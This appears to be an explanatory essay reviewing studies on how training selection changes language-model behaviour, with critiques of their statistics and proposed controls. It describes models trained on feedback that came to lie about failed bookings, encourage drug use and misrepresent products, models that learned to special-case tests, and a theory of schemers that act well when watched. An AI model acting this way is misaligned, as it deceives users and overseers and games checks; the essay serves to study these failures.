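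These examples came from open datasets, not from the model itself, so the comparison shows what selection adds when a model learns from other writers. A model's own answers to a prompt probably vary less in style, which would give a selector less variation to choose from.

### Winning over an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studies selection among a model's own outputs. El and Zou had Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write sales pitches for electronics, campaign speeches for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles, and instructed them to stay faithful to the source. For each of 1,024 items per task, each model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated readers, played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. They then trained each model on the version that most readers preferred, including the reasoning the model wrote before it.

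The trained models won between 50.1% and 56.3% of head-to-head comparisons with the originals on new items. El and Zou then had GPT-4o check the messages for unwanted behaviour. They repeated everything with a second audience, whose members they described only by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of with a short biography. The table shows the change in each behaviour relative to the original model.

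| Behaviour | Qwen, biographies | Llama, biographies | Qwen, demographics | Llama, demographics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | +57% | +6% | +9% | +11% |
| Populist language in speeches | +13% | +6% | +25% | +14% |
| Added numbers in speeches | +22% | +26% | −12% | +2% |
| Added numbers in posts | +139% | −15% | −12% | −25% |
| Encouraging unsafe acts in posts | +6% | +27% | −13% | −8% |

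The paper calls the added numbers disinformation, but the check asked only whether a message contained figures that were not in its source.

Many of these percentages are based on small counts. The 139% rise in added numbers was from 1.7% to 4.0% of Qwen's posts, or about 24 more posts in 1,024. The 57% rise in misrepresentation was about five more pitches. Qwen's win rate in that run was only 0.08 points above even. If misrepresentation had risen because it helps to sell, a model that had hardly become better at selling should have shown little increase in it.

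Populist language is the most convincing case because it increased with both models and both audiences, but single runs are noisy even here. The original Llama had no information about either audience, yet it used populist language in 23.0% of its speeches in the first experiment and 20.9% in the second. This 2.1-point gap is larger than the 1.4-point rise after training with the first audience.

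A second training method also taught the models to predict readers' comments. In a test with real people, participants chose a Llama model's sales pitches over the original model's 56% of the time after this training, so the gain wasn't limited to simulated customers. But GPT-4o-mini wrote the comments, so this method combines self-training with imitation of another model. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different methods. The sales figure comes from training only on winning pitches, which raised misrepresentation by 5.7%.

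El and Zou compared the trained models only with the originals, not with a control trained on unselected outputs, so some of the change might have come from imitation. Adding this control would have taken little work, because for every winning speech they already had a losing one about the same candidate, which they discarded.

### Approval from users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes another experiment, in which simulated users rated replies from Llama-3-8B-Instruct in four kinds of conversation. Users talked about problems such as addiction, asked whether to try something risky, asked political questions, or wanted a ticket from a booking tool that always failed, though they couldn't see the error. After each round, the researchers trained the model to imitate the best-rated sixteenth of the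 conversations and avoid the worst-rated sixteenth. The updated model then held the next set of conversations.

Within a few rounds, the model encouraged drug use and theft and told users that failed bookings had gone through. The simulated users gave high ratings to exactly these replies, so much of this was not a side effect. Three other changes are better described as side effects.

- A model that had trained only on conversations about risky actions also lied consistently about bookings.
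- When the researchers had a trained model reason before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, although its training had included no such reasoning.
- When another model removed harmful conversations from the booking data, the trained model stopped lying about bookings and instead talked users out of making them. Blocking one route to a good rating left selection free to favour the next.

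Williams and colleagues compared their models with the original one and ran no unselected control either. But some of their experiments contain a comparison that serves much the same purpose. In one, only 2% of the users rewarded harmful replies. The model learned to encourage those users' worst impulses while giving everyone else sound advice. In another, half of the users rewarded harmful replies, and the only clue to which half a user belonged to was whether their profile suggested they liked red or blue. The model learned to give harmful replies to the users who liked red. Imitation alone does not explain this link between red and harm, because the same model learned from both groups in the same way and only the ratings differed.

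The model distinguished the two groups less reliably when all users opened with the same message and it had to infer the user's type from the rest of the conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with users who rewarded this and, as a side effect of their selection, in 20% of conversations with users who didn't.

A variant that only imitated the best-rated conversations gave similar results, though more slowly and less reliably, so the harm didn't depend on pushing the model away from bad examples. The experiments used simulated users whose ratings the researchers had made easy to exploit, so they show how training on such ratings can affect a model, but not how often real users give them.

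The trained models also scored about the same as before on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety data to the training mix improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice. A side effect can therefore go unnoticed if the test prompts differ from those used during selection.

### Clean answers that teach cheating

The filter in the next experiment did target the trait that rose. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini simple programming problems with a few test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass every test only by cheating, which meant treating the wrong case as a special exception. When instructed to pass the tests even if that required special-casing, the model cheated 28% of the time.

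They sampled ten solutions per problem under that instruction, selected honest ones, and removed any remaining cheating, partly by hand. This left 146 clean solutions with the reasoning that led to them. A model trained on these with the instruction still in the prompt cheated less afterwards. Another model, trained on the same solutions without the instruction, cheated significantly more than the original model on new problems of the same kind.

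Both models learned from the same filtered text, so the filter can't explain the difference between them. The second training run was a form of context distillation in which the missing context was the invitation to cheat. The changed context increased cheating by more than selection reduced it.

Half of the clean solutions mentioned the tests in their reasoning, 32% stated an aim to pass them, and 20% noted that one was wrong. An example with invented numbers shows how training on such solutions could raise cheating. Suppose that under a prompt that invites cheating, the model discusses the tests in 64 of 100 replies and cheats in 28 of those 64. After the filter removes the cheating, 36 of the remaining 72 replies, or half, still discuss the tests. Suppose also that under the plain prompt, the original model discusses the tests in 20% of its replies and cheats at the same rate when it does.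 Its overall cheating rate is then 8.75%. If training on the filtered replies with the plain prompt raises the share that discuss the tests to 50%, and nothing else changes, cheating would reach about 22%. For the clean examples to lower cheating overall, they would have to cut its rate in replies that discuss the tests from 44% to below 17.5%.

This account also fits the results for other models trained on the same solutions. After training without the invitation, GPT-4o cheated more. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often, cheated less, perhaps because they already focused so much on the tests that the honest endings had more influence. For every model, training without the invitation led to more cheating than training with it. Subliminal learning depends heavily on a shared starting model, so an effect that appears across these models is not purely subliminal.

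One objection in the comments on the post was that filtering might favour problems that are hard to cheat on, where reasoning that mentions cheating doesn't lead to a cheating solution and so passes the filter. Sampling ten solutions per problem reduces this bias, because most problems then yield at least one honest solution, but it may not remove it. Several readers asked for a model trained on the programs without the reasoning. If that model didn't cheat more, the effect must come from the reasoning. Alex Turner, who mentored the project, thinks the result supports the idea that training reinforces the computations behind an action as well as the action itself. Another reader replied that the reasoning was part of the training text, so the experiment shows that models learn the reasoning they are trained to write, which is a weaker claim than one about hidden computations.

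Azarbal later described a method that reverses the arrangement. The model writes outputs under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour and trains on them under a more permissive one, so the change of prompt now encourages good behaviour.

### Patterns that cause their own selection

The selected traits discussed so far are visible in the text. The behavioral selection model, an informal theory from 2025 about what will motivate advanced AI systems, applies the same reasoning to cognitive patterns, the computations inside a system that affect its actions. A pattern has influence to the extent that removing it would change what the system does. Training increases the influence of patterns that produce rewarded behaviour. Under this theory, predicting a system's motives therefore means working out which patterns would produce behaviour that leads to their own selection.

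If a system is rewarded for code that passes tests, at least three kinds of pattern could earn the maximum reward. One has reward itself as its goal. Another, called a schemer, has a goal it can reach only after deployment, such as long-term power, and earns reward in order to be deployed. The third is a patchwork of narrow habits, each suited to one kind of task. All three produce the same behaviour during training, so reward can't be used to tell them apart.

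The reweighting update preserves the relative influence of equally rewarded patterns. The outcome then depends on what the theory calls implicit priors, which include the patterns pretraining has already made common and those a neural network learns most easily. Simplicity may favour one general motive over hundreds of habits, though speed may favour the habits, because acting on them doesn't require reasoning from a distant goal. A strong prior can also keep a less rewarding pattern in place, especially if the more rewarding one never comes up in training.

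According to a 2026 clarification of the theory, systems that behave the same in training may still behave differently later. A system that cheats on tests from habit will probably keep cheating on similar tests, while one that cheats to get reward may look for entirely new ways to get it when the opportunity arises. One proposed experiment would credibly offer a system a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker would be expected to accept, while a system that cares about being deployed would be expected to decline, because its developers would notice and might not deploy it.

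Developers also select by testing systems after training and discarding or retraining those that behave badly. This removes obvious reward-seekers but can favour schemers that behave well whenever somebody might be checking.

The weakest part of the theory is the priors, because nobody has measured most of them. One argument for expecting schemers is that a huge number of long-term goals would lead to scheming, while few other motives fit training equally well. Critics reply that the number of possible goals is uninformative unless we know how likely a neural network is to learn each one. The theory also defines motives so broadly that any behaviour can be described as a collection of motives that each apply in one situation. Unless its users state the priors in advance, they can make the theory fit almost any result.

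A system's final behaviour may also depend on the order of events, not only on which behaviour earns the most reward. If it is caught cheating early and penalised, it may never try a subtler version that would have gone unpunished. The theory also leaves out what a system concludes when it reflects on its own goals, which the 2026 clarification acknowledges might be the main influence on its motives. Nor does it cover learning after deployment, when systems that share a memory could pass each other ideas that no training step rewarded.

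The perfect-labels experiment points to another limit of theories that consider only which behaviour is selected. Reasoning about the tests gained influence even though it didn't help solutions pass the filter and probably made them less likely to pass. Such theories can account for this change only through the priors, while the Price equation includes it in the transmission term.

### Telling selection from style and prompt

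In an experiment like El and Zou's, the easiest test is to count, before any training, how often populist language appears in the winning and losing speeches for the same candidate. If it is equally common in both, selection isn't acting on it directly, and it could be linked to the audience's choices only through features it shares with some other trait.

The next step is to train one model on the winners, one on the losers, and one on a random member of each pair. All three would learn from equal numbers of speeches about the same candidates, generated with the same prompt and sampling settings. Winners and losers together make up the model's unfiltered output, so the average effects of selecting them should be equal and opposite at the start of training, as with right and wrong answers. For small changes, half the difference between the winner and loser models measures selection, and their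 average change from the original model measures imitation. For example, if populist language starts at 25% and ends at 30% after training on winners and 24% after training on losers, selection accounts for 3 points of the winner model's 5-point rise and imitation for 2. If the two effects add up, the random model should end near 27%.

To find out which trait the audience is selecting for, researchers can keep only the pairs of outputs that match on the trait they suspect is responsible. For example, if flattery still increases when the chosen and rejected outputs are equally long, the increase was not a side effect of selection for length.

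Measuring a prompt's effect requires a separate comparison. Researchers would generate one set of outputs under a prompt that invites the behavior and another under a plain prompt, then train on each set under both prompts. They would run the whole experiment twice, once with filtered outputs and once with randomly selected ones. Azarbal and colleagues varied the training prompt and compared all-honest with all-cheating data. Including randomly selected outputs would also show how much of the inviting prompt's effect the filter had cancelled.

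A change of character involves more than one trait, so researchers would have to measure many traits, using prompts unlike those used in training. They should choose the traits beforehand and correct for the number of tests, since testing 20 unaffected traits at the 5% level produces one false positive on average. They should also repeat the training itself with different random seeds.
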